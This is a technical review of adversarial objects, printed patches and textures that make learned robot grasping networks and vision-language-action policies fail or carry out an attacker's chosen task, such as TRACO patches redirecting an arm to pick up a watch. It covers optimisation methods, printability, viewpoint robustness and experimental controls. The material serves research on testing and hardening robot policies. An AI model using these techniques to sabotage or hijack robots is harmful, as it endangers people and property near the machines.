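# Adversarial objects and textures against learned robotic grasping and manipulation

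## How robots learn to grasp and manipulate, and how they can be fooled

Robotic grasping means getting a mechanical hand to take hold of an object and keep hold of it while the arm moves. Engineers long used geometry and mechanics to compute from a model of the object where the fingers should go. Since the mid-2010s neural networks have taken over much of this work, because a network can choose a grasp from a camera image for an object that nobody has modelled. Researchers in image recognition had already found that tiny, carefully computed changes to a picture could make a network misclassify it. A robot that picks its grasps with a network has the same weakness, and it can also be fooled by physical changes, such as a bump on the object, a pattern on its surface or a printed sheet lying next to it.

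An adversarial object is one designed by computation to make a robot fail. Some objects are awkward for any robot to handle, so the meaning of a failure depends on the mechanics.

### The mechanics of a two-finger grasp

Most robots in this literature use a parallel-jaw gripper, whose two fingers close towards each other along one line. Each finger can press into the object along the surface normal and drag it sideways through friction. Coulomb's law requires that $\|f_t\| \le \mu f_n$, where $f_n$ is the pressing force, $f_t$ the sideways force and $\mu$ the coefficient of friction. The forces that satisfy this inequality fill a cone around the normal, called the friction cone, with half-angle $\arctan\mu$, or about 27 degrees at $\mu = 0.5$. Tedrake (2020) explains in *Robotic Manipulation*, the notes for an MIT course, that if some force inside the cone can stop the surfaces sliding, friction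 supplies it, and otherwise the contact slips.

When two fingers squeeze an object, their forces can cancel without twisting it only if both act along the line between the two contacts. That line must therefore lie inside the friction cone at both contacts, which is called the antipodal condition. In practice, this means finding two patches of surface that face away from each other. Tedrake uses a stricter version, in which the two normals are exactly opposed and lie on one line, and then relaxes it for real sensor data, where perfect pairs are rare.

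A grasp also has to hold the object against gravity, knocks and the arm's acceleration. These push the object and usually twist it too, so it helps to combine force and torque into one six-dimensional vector, called a wrench. A finger that applies force $f$ at point $c$ on an object with centre of mass $z$ contributes the wrench $w = (f,\ (c - z)\times f)$. A grasp has force closure if the fingers can balance any external wrench by pressing hard enough.

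Force closure is a yes-or-no property, and a planner needs a ranking. In 1992 Ferrari and Canny, in *Planning Optimal Grasps*, discussed two ways of getting one, and a 2016 primer, *Multi-Fingered Robotic Grasping*, describes the result as the field's most commonly used criterion. The recipe is:

1. Replace each friction cone by a pyramid with a few edges, and take one force along each edge, scaled so that its normal component is 1.
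2. Convert each of these forces to a wrench.
3. Take the convex hull of all the wrenches, that is, the smallest convex body containing them.
4. If the origin lies outside the hull, there is no force closure. If it lies inside, the quality is the distance from the origin to the nearest face.

In symbols, $\varepsilon = \max\{r \ge 0 : B(0,r) \subseteq \mathrm{conv}(W)\}$, where $W$ is the set of wrenches and $B(0,r)$ is the ball of radius $r$ around the origin. The value $\varepsilon$ is the largest disturbance the grasp can resist in its weakest direction with one unit of total squeezing force.

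For example, suppose two fingers press at the middle of opposite sides of a two-dimensional block of half-width 1. The wrenches have three components (two of force, one of torque), and the four cone edges give $(1, \mu, -\mu)$, $(1, -\mu, \mu)$, $(-1, \mu, \mu)$ and $(-1, -\mu, -\mu)$. These are the corners of a tetrahedron whose faces all lie at distance $\mu/\sqrt{\mu^2+2}$ from the origin, so the quality is 1/3 at $\mu = 0.5$ and about 0.17 at $\mu = 0.25$. If one side of the block tilts by 30 degrees while $\mu$ stays at 0.5, the line between the fingers falls outside that side's 27-degree cone, so the origin leaves the hull and the grasp loses force closure. Small changes in surface angle can greatly weaken a grasp, and most adversarial shapes exploit this.

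The number depends on some modelling choices. Force and torque have different units, and Ferrari and Canny admit that the scale between them is somewhat arbitrary. They also define a second version, which limits each finger's force separately instead of the total, and the two versions can rank the same pair of grasps in opposite orders. In three dimensions, two point contacts cannot resist a twist about the line that joins them, as Tedrake points out, so every two-finger grasp would score zero. Real fingertips are soft and touch over a patch, so *Grasp Proposal Networks* (2020) adds one more wrench per contact, a pure torque about the normal, and other work makes similar changes. Because of these choices, quality values from different papers are rarely comparable.

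A robot never places its fingers exactly where it planned, and it does not know the friction coefficient. Ferrari-Canny quality gives some protection against these errors. *Grasp Execution Without a Planner* (2026) states that a grasp with quality $\varepsilon$ keeps force closure as long as no wrench in the set moves by more than $\varepsilon$. But a grasp can score well at the planned position and fail two millimetres to the left, so the usual remedy is to average $\varepsilon$ over many random errors in pose and friction. In *graspit-py*, which is software for multi-fingered hands, Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026) explain why the two kinds of error need different treatment. A pose error changes which points the fingers touch, so the simulator has to close the hand again for every sample. A friction error leaves the contacts alone and changes the forces they can carry. According to *FIRMGrasp*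 (2026), the hull can only shrink as friction falls. When a perturbed hand fails to close properly, Enwerem and colleagues count that sample as zero quality instead of dropping it. They rank grasps by the average over the worst samples, because a plain average can hide the occasional failures of a grasp that is usually excellent.

### Networks that score grasps

All of the above assumes a model of the object. A robot facing an unfamiliar object instead has a depth image, which records a distance at each pixel and shows only the object's near side. A grasp-quality network learns to predict from this image the result that a mechanical analysis of the whole shape would give.

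Mahler, Liang and colleagues (2017) trained the standard example, the network in *Dex-Net 2.0*, without any real grasps. They started from 1,500 three-dimensional models, rescaled to fit the gripper. They sampled up to 100 antipodal grasps per model and computed the robust Ferrari-Canny quality of each, averaging over errors in the object's pose, the gripper's pose and the friction coefficient. A grasp counted as good if this average exceeded 0.002 and the gripper hit neither object nor table. They then rendered depth images of the models resting on a table and cropped a 32-by-32-pixel image for each grasp, centred on the grasp and rotated so that the fingers close along the middle row. This gave 6.7 million examples, about 21% of them good. The network takes the cropped image and the gripper's distance from the camera and outputs a probability that the grasp is good. During training, they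 added noise resembling a real depth camera's.

On the robot, the planner finds sharp depth edges in the image, draws random pairs of edge pixels, and keeps the pairs that satisfy the antipodal condition. The network then scores each remaining pair, and the arm executes the highest-scoring grasp that it can reach without hitting the table. Planning takes 0.8 seconds. On ten household objects new to the network, 80% of 50 grasps succeeded. On eight 3D-printed shapes with deliberately awkward geometry, 93% of grasps succeeded after extra training on those shapes.

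On held-out synthetic images, the network agreed with the mechanical label 85.7% of the time. This is only a modest improvement on rejecting every grasp, which would score roughly 79% because about 21% of the examples were good. On the household objects, 40 of the network's 50 chosen grasps succeeded, including all 29 that it gave a probability above one half. A low score was weak evidence that a grasp would fail, since 11 of the 21 grasps that the network rated as probably bad also succeeded.

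*Closing the Loop for Robotic Grasping* (Morrison, Corke and Leitner, 2018) trained a network that predicts grasps without sampling candidates. It outputs a grasp quality, angle and opening width for every pixel of the depth image, using 62,420 parameters compared with Dex-Net's roughly 18 million. People labeled the training data by marking good grasps on images of real objects. The whole pipeline runs in 19 milliseconds, fast enough to update the grasp while the arm is moving.

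### Grasps from any direction

Both of these systems grasp from straight above. A 6-DoF grasp detector can also choose grasps from other directions, because it predicts all six degrees of freedom (DoF), three of position and three of rotation. Its input is normally a point cloud, the set of three-dimensional points that a depth camera measures. *An Economic Framework for 6-DoF Grasp Detection* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) divides these detectors into two groups. Early detectors sampled many candidate grasps and scored each one with a network, much as Dex-Net does. This is slow because there are so many possible grasps. GraspNet-1Billion, a widely used dataset, labels 14,400 for a point on an object, combining 300 approach directions, 12 rotations and 4 depths. Newer detectors output grasps directly.

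Sundermeyer, Mousavian and colleagues (2021) simplified grasp prediction in *Contact-GraspNet*. In most two-finger grasps, the camera can see at least one of the two contact points, so their network treats every measured point as a possible contact. For each point it predicts four things: whether a good grasp touches the object there, the direction $\mathbf{b}$ from this finger to the other, the direction $\mathbf{a}$ of approach, and the opening width $w$. The gripper's position follows from the contact point $\mathbf{c}$ as $\mathbf{t} = \mathbf{c} + \tfrac{w}{2}\mathbf{b} + d\,\mathbf{a}$, where $d$ is a fixed length of the gripper. They trained the network on about 17 million simulated grasps. On a real arm, with 51 unfamiliar objects in cluttered scenes, the robot picked up 84% at the first attempt and 90% within two.

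The formula ties the gripper's position to a measured point, so anything that shifts, adds or hides points can change where the detector places the grasp, as well as the grasp's score.

### Policies that turn images into movements

A visuomotor policy maps camera images, often with the arm's joint readings, to the arm's next movements. It does not predict a grasp separately, and picking up an object is one phase of the movement it controls. The common training method is behaviour cloning, in which people demonstrate a task, usually by steering the robot remotely, and the network learns to reproduce the recorded action for each recorded image.

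People do the same task in different ways, going left round an obstacle one time and right the next, and a network that predicts the average action would drive into the obstacle. A diffusion policy avoids this by starting from a sequence of random actions and removing noise over $K$ steps, using the camera image as a guide at each step, until a plausible movement remains. The robot executes the first few actions, takes a new image and starts again.

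A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a visuomotor policy built on a network already trained on large amounts of images and text. It takes an image and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate", so one model can cover many tasks. Some VLAs output actions as discrete tokens, as a language model outputs words, and others attach a diffusion-like component that generates continuous movements.

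Neither kind outputs a grasp score that one could hold up against the mechanics, and this makes their failures harder to diagnose.

### How to compute an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, usually slightly, so that a network gives a wrong output. The basic tool for finding one is projected gradient descent. Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce an error. The attacker freezes the weights and adjusts the input instead. Let $I$ be the image, $\delta$ the change to it and $L$ a loss that is low when the attack succeeds, for instance the predicted quality of a grasp that really is good. Starting from $\delta = 0$, the attacker repeats

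$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L),\ -\sigma,\ \sigma\big).$$

The attacker uses the gradient $\nabla_\delta L$ to find whether brightening or darkening each pixel lowers the loss, then moves every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in that direction. Clipping, the "projection", brings any pixel that is more than $\sigma$ from its original value back to that limit. A typical limit is 8/255 of the brightness range, a change people hardly notice.

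Attacks need to be adapted for diffusion policies, because these policies produce an action through a long chain of denoising steps, and computing a gradient through all of them takes a lot of computation. *Diffusion Policy Attacker* (Chen, Xue and Chen, 2024) targets a single denoising step instead. It adds a known amount of noise to a good action sequence, then searches for the change to the image that makes the network's estimate of that noise as wrong as possible. To force a particular bad movement, it replaces the good sequence with that movement and makes the estimate as accurate as possible. On a simulated task of picking up a can, a policy that succeeded in 92% of runs succeeded in 88% with random noise added to the images, and in 2% or less with a perturbation computed afresh for every frame.

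The same idea applies to physical objects, but the attacker changes different variables. For a shape, the variables are the positions of points on the surface, and a penalty on roughness or on distance from the original shape replaces $\sigma$. For a printed patch, the variables are the colours inside it, which can take any value, and the attacker averages the loss over many positions and viewing angles, a technique called expectation over transformation.

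All of this requires the network's weights, which makes these white-box attacks. In a black-box attack, which doesn't use the weights, the attacker can try many variants, observe the scores or the robot's behaviour, and keep what works. A common way to organise this search is the cross-entropy method, which samples a batch of candidates, keeps the best fraction, fits a probability distribution to them, and samples again from that distribution. (Mahler and colleagues use it for the opposite purpose, to find better grasps.) The attacker can also compute a white-box attack on their own model and hope that it transfers to the target. Black-box methods also help where no gradient exists, for example when the loss depends on a physics simulator that cannot provide one.

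### A hard object or a deceived network

If a robot reliably picks up a mug but drops it after someone alters the mug, there are two possible explanations. The altered mug may have no good grasps left, so any planner would fail, even one given its exact shape. Or good grasps may remain, but the network evaluates them incorrectly.

The literature does not always distinguish objects that are physically hard to grasp from attacks that only fool a network. Wang, Tseng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Grasp Objects*, define their objects as physically similar to a given object but much less graspable for a specified policy. They measure graspability with the reliability score of Dex-Net 1.0, which is based on the mechanics of grasping a known shape, so a lower score means the object is physically harder to grasp. Other attacks target only a network's predictions. Wang, Han and colleagues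 (2025), in *AdvGrasp*, argue that fooling a grasp-quality network need not disrupt the grasp. They illustrate this with an unaltered scene in which a grasp that the network scored highly failed and one that it scored low succeeded. This is only one scene, but the 11 successes among Dex-Net's 21 low-rated grasps also support their argument.

The test that separates the two explanations is to search the altered object for its best grasp using the full shape, and compare that with the grasp the network chose. Write $q(g, O)$ for the mechanical quality of grasp $g$ on object $O$, $M(O)$ for the highest quality among all grasps the gripper can reach, and $\hat g$ for the network's choice. The network's regret is $R(O) = M(O) - q(\hat g, O)$, the quality that it leaves on the table. When an attacker turns $O$ into $O'$, the loss in quality of the executed grasp splits exactly into two parts:

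$$\underbrace{M(O) - M(O')}_{\text{the object got harder}} + \underbrace{R(O') - R(O)}_{\text{the network got worse}}.$$

If the first part accounts for nearly everything, the object is hard to grasp and we learn little about the network, but if the second part does, the attack deceived the network.

Mechanical quality is itself calculated from a model with assumed friction and idealised fingertips, so the best grasp the search finds should be tested on a real robot before anyone concludes that the object is graspable. The second part also combines everything that happens between the object and the decision. Some of Dex-Net 2.0's failures involved thin parts that the depth camera did not register, so the network never received the information. Others involved narrow openings where only a few precise grasps work and random sampling can miss them all, leaving the network without a good one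 to score. "Deception" is a poor description of either failure. Giving the network a clean rendered image tests for the first problem, and giving it a good grasp to score tests for the second.

Attacks that leave the shape unchanged are easier to interpret. A new colour pattern or a patch on the table does not change $M(O)$, as long as the surface is no more slippery and the patch is not in the way, so the first part is zero. The pattern may still simply hide something or distract the policy as any unfamiliar object would, so the control is a random pattern of the same size in the same place. Visuomotor policies have no $\hat g$ to score, so when the shape does change they need a different comparison, in which a planner with full knowledge of the shape, or a person steering the same arm, attempts the same altered object.

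### What happens after one bad frame

A planner like Dex-Net's chooses a grasp from a single image and executes it without checking again, so if the image misleads it, the grasp fails. A system that keeps taking images as it moves may be able to correct a mistake. Morrison and colleagues' network updates the arm's motion up to 50 times a second, so a single corrupted image sends the arm in a wrong direction for only about 20 milliseconds before the next image corrects it. When somebody moved the object during the attempt, their robot succeeded in 83% of attempts on the same eight awkward shapes and 88% on household objects.

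Cloned policies have a harder time recovering from mistakes because their demonstrations only show what to do in situations that competent people got into. A bad action can take the arm somewhere that no demonstration covers, where the next action is likely to be worse, so errors can build up. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability 1% at each of 100 steps. If it recovers at once, it makes one bad move per run on average. If it never recovers after the first mistake, the average is about 37. Real policies fall somewhere in between, and some errors, such as knocking the object off the table, can't be undone. Diffusion policies have the added disadvantage of executing several actions from each image before they process a new one.

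A physical attack usually affects many camera frames because a patch on the table or a pattern on the object stays in view, but how well it works can vary from frame to frame. On a simulated lifting task, Chen and colleagues' policy succeeded in every run with clean images. One fixed perturbation, applied to all frames and aimed at a chosen bad movement, reduced success only to 94%, while one recomputed for each frame reduced it to 2%. On the can task, the fixed perturbation cut success from 92% to 8%. A printed object is closer to the fixed kind because its maker has to choose the design in advance and cannot change it as the arm moves.

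## What changes when a perturbation must be printed and placed

An attacker who can edit the camera stream can set every pixel of every frame exactly. A printed pattern reaches the network only after the printer, the lighting, the camera and the arm's motion have changed how it looks. It also covers only the surface it sits on, whereas a pixel attack can change the whole image.

Very faint perturbations rarely survive printing and placement. The usual pixel limit of 8/255 is about 3% of the brightness range, while *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) allowed for lighting that halves or doubles the brightness of a printed object. Most physical attacks therefore use bold, visible patterns in a limited area.

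### Colour and light

A printer cannot reproduce every colour that a screen can show, and the camera shifts the colours again. One remedy is to penalise colours that won't print. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, added a non-printability score to their loss. With $P$ the set of printable colours and $R$ the set of colours in the design, it is

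$$\mathrm{NPS} = \sum_{c \in R}\ \prod_{p \in P} |c - p|.$$

A colour that matches a printable one makes one factor zero, so it costs nothing.

Another remedy is to measure the colour error and correct for it. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) describes doing this for an attack called TRACO by printing a colour chart, photographing it with the robot's own camera, and fitting a polynomial that predicts how each intended colour will look. But calibration only corrects errors that repeat, and Athalye and colleagues found that colours varied from one 3D print to the next. They therefore designed for random errors, multiplying each colour channel by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3.

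Lighting is manageable on a matte surface under even light, where it roughly scales and shifts each colour channel. Glare is harder to handle because a shiny spot moves with the camera and can push pixels to full brightness, erasing the pattern there. In *Physical Adversarial Textures That Fool Visual Object Tracking*, Wiyatno and Xu (2019) assumed matte surfaces when they designed posters to confuse a network that a drone used to follow a person. They displayed the posters on a television. The tracker locked onto the poster in 57 of 80 runs when the drone held still, and in 6 of 18 when it flew after the person. Wiyatno and Xu attribute the drop to motion blur, uneven light and reflections. They also note that the drone's momentum often brought the tracker back to the person, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of blur.

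### Distance, angle and the arm in the way

At distance $d$, a camera with field of view $\theta$ sees a strip $2d\tan(\theta/2)$ wide. If software resizes the image to $N$ pixels across, a patch of width $s$ that faces the camera spans

$$n = \frac{N s}{2 d \tan(\theta/2)}\ \text{pixels}.$$

Many vision networks take images 224 pixels square. In such an image, from a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a 5 cm square patch is about 16 pixels wide at 60 cm and covers 0.5% of the image. At 30 cm it is about 32 pixels wide and covers 2%. However finely the attacker prints it, the patch occupies only about 260 of the image's roughly 50,000 pixels at 60 cm. TRACO's patches cover about 3.5% of the image in one of its two simulators, which would take a sheet 13 cm wide at 60 cm from this camera. An attack can fail because the patch is too small, as Wiyatno and Xu's did when they halved their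 poster.

Tilting the patch shrinks it further in one direction, by the cosine of the angle, so at 60 degrees the 16-by-16 patch becomes 16 by 8. *Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in simulation on a policy that steers a gripper towards a soup can using a wrist camera. A flat patch drew the gripper towards it in 73% of runs when the camera saw it nearly face-on, but in only 10.6% at 70 to 90 degrees. A patterned solid object lost less of its effect, which is one reason to wrap the pattern around an object, using a renderer that can pass gradients back to the texture.

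Many robots have both a fixed camera and a wrist camera, and one sheet has to work in both. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, place a 25 cm square on a simulated table, project its four corners into each camera's image, and stretch the pattern to fill the resulting quadrilateral. Then they check each pixel $x$ in each camera $v$ for anything in front of the patch:

$$M_v(x) = \mathbf{1}\big[z_{\text{patch},v}(x) \le z_{\text{scene},v}(x) + \delta\big].$$

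Here $z$ is depth and $\delta$ is a small tolerance. Where the arm or an object blocks the view, $M_v$ is zero and the original pixel stays. Gradients from the visible pixels in both views update the same 50-by-50 grid of colours.

With a wrist camera, the robot's movement also determines whether the pattern stays in view. An attack that pushes the arm away can move the pattern out of the frame, after which the policy recovers. Lee and colleagues found that the policy failed in 15% of runs when they optimised a texture only to make the actions wrong, and in 82% when they optimised it to pull the gripper towards the patterned object, which keeps the object in view.

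Partial occlusion weakened the attack but did not stop it. On a real robot in one of the two test scenes, the policy failed in 73% to 77% of trials when the patterned object was fully visible, and in 57% when 40% to 70% of it was hidden.

### Shapes that a printer can make and a gripper can hold

An optimiser that moves points on a surface can easily produce a shape that no printer can build. The mesh must be closed, so that it has a definite inside, and must not intersect itself. Walls and spikes thinner than the printer's nozzle, often 0.4 mm on a desktop machine, print badly or not at all, and sloping faces turn into small steps.

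The gripper can also reduce the effect of small changes in shape. Many fingers have rubber pads, and a pad that compresses by a millimetre can close over a half-millimetre bump and press on the surface around it. A simulator with rigid fingers would place the contact on the bump and predict a failure that doesn't occur with the real gripper.

The same file printed in two plastics could give opposite results if their friction differs. Suppose an attack tilts one face by 20 degrees. At $\mu = 0.5$, the tilt is within the friction cone's 27-degree half-angle and the grasp holds, but at $\mu = 0.3$ the half-angle shrinks to 17 degrees and the grasp slips.

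A printed copy also usually weighs less than the original. To lift a mass $m$ against gravity $g$, each of two fingers must press with at least $mg/2\mu$. At a friction coefficient of $\mu = 0.5$, that is 2.9 newtons for a 300 g mug and 0.6 newtons for a 60 g hollow print, so a grip too weak to hold the mug can still lift the print. Ballast such as lead can restore the weight, but its position affects the centre of mass and therefore the torques. The fair comparison for an altered print is therefore a print of the unaltered shape in the same material and with the same weight.

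### Expectation over transformation

Nobody can predict the exact view a robot will have of a printed pattern, and Athalye and colleagues introduced expectation over transformation for this reason. The attacker solves

$$p^\star = \arg\min_p\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(f(t(p)))\big] \approx \arg\min_p\ \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} L(f(t_i(p))).$$

Here $p$ is the design, $f$ the network and $L$ the attacker's loss. Each $t$ is one random combination of viewpoint, lighting and placement, and $t(p)$ is the resulting image. At every step the attacker draws a new batch of $B$ combinations, averages the gradients of $L$ over the batch and adjusts the design. An attacker designing a shape can also sample errors in pose and friction, as is done when computing robust grasp quality.

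The choice of $T$ matters a great deal. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) tested patches against image classifiers inside three-dimensional reconstructions of real scenes. Patches designed without this averaging had almost no effect away from the view they were made for. Sampling a wide range of transformations helped a lot, but widening the range further added little. Nearly all the benefit came from geometric transformations (rotation, scale and perspective), and sampling only blur and image noise left the attack close to useless. Wiyatno and Xu found that varying the background made little difference, but a wider range of lighting greatly slowed the optimisation.

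The method has limits:

- It guarantees nothing outside $T$, as Athalye and colleagues point out. A wider $T$ generally needs a more visible perturbation, and if $T$ is too wide no design works.
- It cannot bring back detail that the camera doesn't resolve.
- An average hides where the failures are. A patch that works from every view on the left and none on the right scores the same as one that works half the time everywhere, though the two would affect a moving arm quite differently.
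- The formula scores images one at a time, whereas a robot's next image depends on its last action. Lee and colleagues partly address this by running the policy for ten steps at a time during optimisation and using the views that it actually reaches.

### Early physical attacks

Researchers at first disagreed about whether physical attacks worked at all. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes an initial demonstration in 2016, a 2017 claim that such attacks fail under realistic changes of view, and two later results that contradicted that claim.

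Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with colours optimised to make a standard classifier label it a rifle, then photographed it 100 times from many sides. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, something else wrong in 16, and a turtle in 2. It labelled a baseball designed to pass for an espresso as an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs. Prints with ordinary colours were classified correctly every time, so printing alone did not cause the errors.

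Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. The classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen in all of their laboratory images and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car, but it received images already cropped to the sign. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), a rebuttal, reported that the altered signs did not fool detectors, which have to find the sign in the full scene. Eykholt and colleagues later extended their method to one such detector. A manipulation policy also receives the full scene, so success against a classifier given cropped images is weak evidence that an attack would work on a robot.

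*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test on a real robot, a small wheeled toy that had learned to drive around a playground without hitting the walls. The team printed a patch designed to trigger a bad action and viewed it from 50 angles. With access to the network's weights, the attack succeeded 55% of the time when the patch was straight ahead, and 33% to 48% when it was off to one side, above or below. A version that could only query the network succeeded 50% of the time with the patch straight ahead. The robot had only three actions, so a patch that made it choose at random would trigger the intended one about a third of the time. The results table has no row for a random patch, so the lower success rates are hard to interpret.

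### Controls for a physical test

The robot first has to attempt the task with the unperturbed object, because real policies can fail without an attack. It then has to attempt it with a random patch of the same size in the same place, to separate the effect of the optimised pattern from the effect of any patch. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, FastWAM, a policy that also learns to predict how the scene will change, succeeded in 95.5% of runs with no patch, 62% with a random patch and 35% with an optimised one. More than half of the total drop came from having any strange pattern under the object. Another policy, LaWAM, fell from 99% to 92% with the random patch and to 42% with the optimised one, so the random-patch control has to be repeated for each policy.

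This control matters less when the attacker wants one particular wrong behaviour, because that rarely happens by accident. In the TRACO simulations, random patches made robots carry out the attacker's chosen task in at most 1.6% of runs. In the real-arm test, the robot was told to pick up a toy bee, and the attack was meant to make it pick up a watch. Without a patch, the robot picked up the bee in all 15 trials, and the watch in 14 of 15 when told to. With a printed patch on the wall, it picked up the watch instead of the bee in 8 of 15 trials using TRACO and 4 of 15 using an older attack.

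The 95% intervals for those two results are roughly 30% to 75% and 11% to 52%. Two equally good patches would differ by at least as much as these two did about a quarter of the time. The test is good evidence that a printed patch can redirect a real arm, but only weak evidence that TRACO beats the older method. Estimating a rate near one half to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 trials. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so they don't count as separate trials, and for the stop sign the number of drives matters more than the number of frames.

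Placement has to follow the same protocol in every condition. When Liu and colleagues moved their optimised patch from under the target object to other spots on the table, FastWAM's success rate rose from 35% to between 76% and 85%. Comparing an optimised patch under the object with a random one in the corner would therefore be meaningless. Alternating the conditions also helps, so that changing daylight or a worn finger pad affects them equally.

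### Pasted and placed patches

Many published attacks never put a patch in front of a camera. Software overwrites part of the image after the camera has taken it:

$$\tilde{x} = (1 - M)\odot x + M \odot \delta,$$

where $x$ is the image, $\delta$ now stands for the patch positioned in it, $M$ marks the pixels it covers and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) formulates its attack on VLAs this way, with random placements and a limit on area. Doing this to a working robot requires access to its camera stream, and an attacker with that access could change the whole image anyway. A patch on the table requires only access to the table. But a pasted patch can stay sharp and evenly lit, and unless the software checks depth it covers the gripper when the gripper should cover it.

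Yuan and Zhang compared printed patches with digitally pasted ones. They attached printed patches to seven objects, including a stop sign and a laptop, and photographed each scene from about 300 views. Then they pasted the same patches, warped to fit each view, onto clean images of the scenes. Overall, the pasted patches fooled the classifier 52% of the time and the printed ones 45%, but the gap varied with viewing angle. For views within a metre and at least 45 degrees off-centre, pasted patches succeeded 60% of the time and printed ones 0.2%. Nearly head-on at the same distance, printed patches did better, succeeding 63% of the time compared with 50% for pasted ones.

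Yuan and Zhang argue that pasting preserves a front-facing appearance that a real patch loses at an angle. Angle cannot be the full explanation, because printed patches worked in 67% of equally oblique views between one and three metres away. Embedding the patch in a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene gave much better predictions, with success rates of 0% for the close oblique views and 46% overall, but it overestimated success beyond three metres.

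The simulated patches of Liu and colleagues get perspective and occlusion right, but objects and fingers pass through them. A real sheet under an object can wrinkle, slide or lift when the gripper pulls. *TRAP* (2026) tests a more natural arrangement, with the patch as a tablecloth under the objects, and reports that the attack still works. It also reports that large arm movements weaken a patch, because they change so much else in the image.

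## Shapes altered so that no two faces oppose each other

A two-finger gripper needs two patches of surface that face away from each other, so one way to defeat it is to alter the object until no such pair remains. Wang and colleagues tried this in *Adversarial Grasp Objects*, a 2019 paper from the Berkeley laboratory that built Dex-Net. They altered simple shapes by computer, 3D-printed some and tested whether a real gripper could pick them up.

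Their search for a shape that resembles a given object but is much less graspable can be written as an optimisation problem:

$$O' = \arg\min_X\, G(X) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(X, O) \le \delta,$$

where $O$ is the original, $G$ is graspability, $d$ measures how much the shape has changed, and $\delta$ is the largest change allowed. Most of what the results mean depends on the choice of $G$.

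### Measuring graspability

$G$ summarises the quality of an object's thousands of possible grasps as one number. Wang and colleagues use the 75th percentile. *EGAD! an Evolved Grasping Analysis Dataset for diversity and reproducibility* (Morrison, Corke and Leitner, 2020) adopts this measure to grade objects by difficulty, and describes how to calculate it by sampling antipodal grasps all over the object, computing the quality of each, and taking the value that a quarter of them exceed.

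The Berkeley work takes the quality of each grasp from Dex-Net 1.0, an earlier planner that works from a complete mesh. According to Berkeley AUTOLAB's project page, *Dex-Net*, this quality is the probability of force closure when the object's pose, the gripper's pose and the friction all vary. *Dex-Net as a Service (DNaaS)*, by Li, DeRose and colleagues, describes the calculation. The software picks a point on the mesh, draws a random direction inside the friction cone there, and follows it through the object to the far side. If the two points form an antipodal pair that fits between the jaws, they become a candidate grasp. The software then shifts the object and gripper by small random amounts, draws a friction coefficient, and checks whether the line between the new contacts still lies inside the friction cones. Repeating this many times gives the probability.

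The calculation uses no camera image and no grasp-quality network, so the search was not designed to exploit a network's mistakes. Dex-Net 1.0 does contain a neural network, but only to identify similar objects in its database.

Suppose each of a cube's three pairs of opposing faces supplies a third of the sampled grasps. Spoiling two of the pairs doesn't lower the percentile score, because a third of the grasps are still good and a high score requires only a quarter. Spoiling the last pair then brings the score down all at once. An object with 20% perfect grasps and 80% hopeless ones scores zero, although a planner that knows the shape could pick it up every time. $G$ measures how common good grasps are, so it can fall a long way while $M(O)$, the quality of the best available grasp, stays the same.

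### Three ways to find the shape

Two of the three algorithms edit a mesh directly. A mesh describes a surface as flat faces that meet at corners called vertices, so moving a vertex tilts every face that shares it. Both algorithms move the vertices of antipodal faces until the faces no longer oppose each other. One moves them at random and the other systematically, and geometric constraints keep the result close to the original shape.

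*Adversarial Objects Train Robots To Improve Ability To Grasp* (Low, 2019), a repost of Evan Ackerman's article in *IEEE Spectrum*, describes an example of the random version. The team started with a cuboctahedron, which has six square faces and eight triangular ones, and kept perturbing its vertices in simulation until no two surfaces directly opposed each other. This is harder than it is for a cube, because the shape has seven opposing pairs and each vertex belongs to four faces, so a move that breaks one pair can disturb several others.

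No deformation can remove every pair of opposing points from a closed surface while keeping it smooth. The two points furthest apart always face in exactly opposite directions along the line that joins them, since otherwise sliding one of them along the surface would increase the distance. The attacker can make this pair too far apart for the gripper to span, or add edges and corners, where the direction the surface faces changes abruptly. On a bottle, the pair runs roughly from cap to base, so it is usually too far apart already.

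The third algorithm generates new shapes instead of editing an existing one. It represents a shape by a signed distance function, which gives the distance from any point to the nearest part of the surface. The value is negative inside the object, positive outside and zero on the surface. Wang and colleagues use a discrete version, which stores these values on a grid of fixed size. This suits a neural network better than a mesh, because meshes can differ in how many vertices they have and how those vertices are connected.

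The network is a generative adversarial network, or GAN. It has two parts, a generator that turns random numbers into shapes and a discriminator that learns to tell those shapes from training examples. Training them against each other pushes the generator towards shapes that resemble the examples. ("Adversarial" refers here to the contest between the two parts, and has nothing to do with fooling a robot.)

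A GAN trained on bottles would just produce more bottles, so Wang and colleagues combined it with the cross-entropy method. The GAN replaces the probability distribution that the method refits in each round. It generates a batch of shapes, Dex-Net 1.0 scores them, and the GAN is then trained on the least graspable ones. *Feedback GAN (FBGAN) for DNA* (2018) had used a similar loop to generate genes for proteins with desired properties, and Gupta and Zou point out there that the scorer need not be differentiable. The loop can therefore use Dex-Net 1.0, whose random sampling and pass-or-fail checks give the generator no useful gradient.

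### How much graspability fell

Wang and colleagues tested all three algorithms on pairs of intersecting cylinders, pairs of intersecting prisms, and bottles from ShapeNet, a public library of 3D models. The table gives the reduction in graspability.

| Algorithm | Intersected cylinders | Intersected prisms | Bottles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random perturbation | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Systematic perturbation | 32% | 11% | 21% |
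| Cross-entropy method with GAN | 22% | 36% | 17% |

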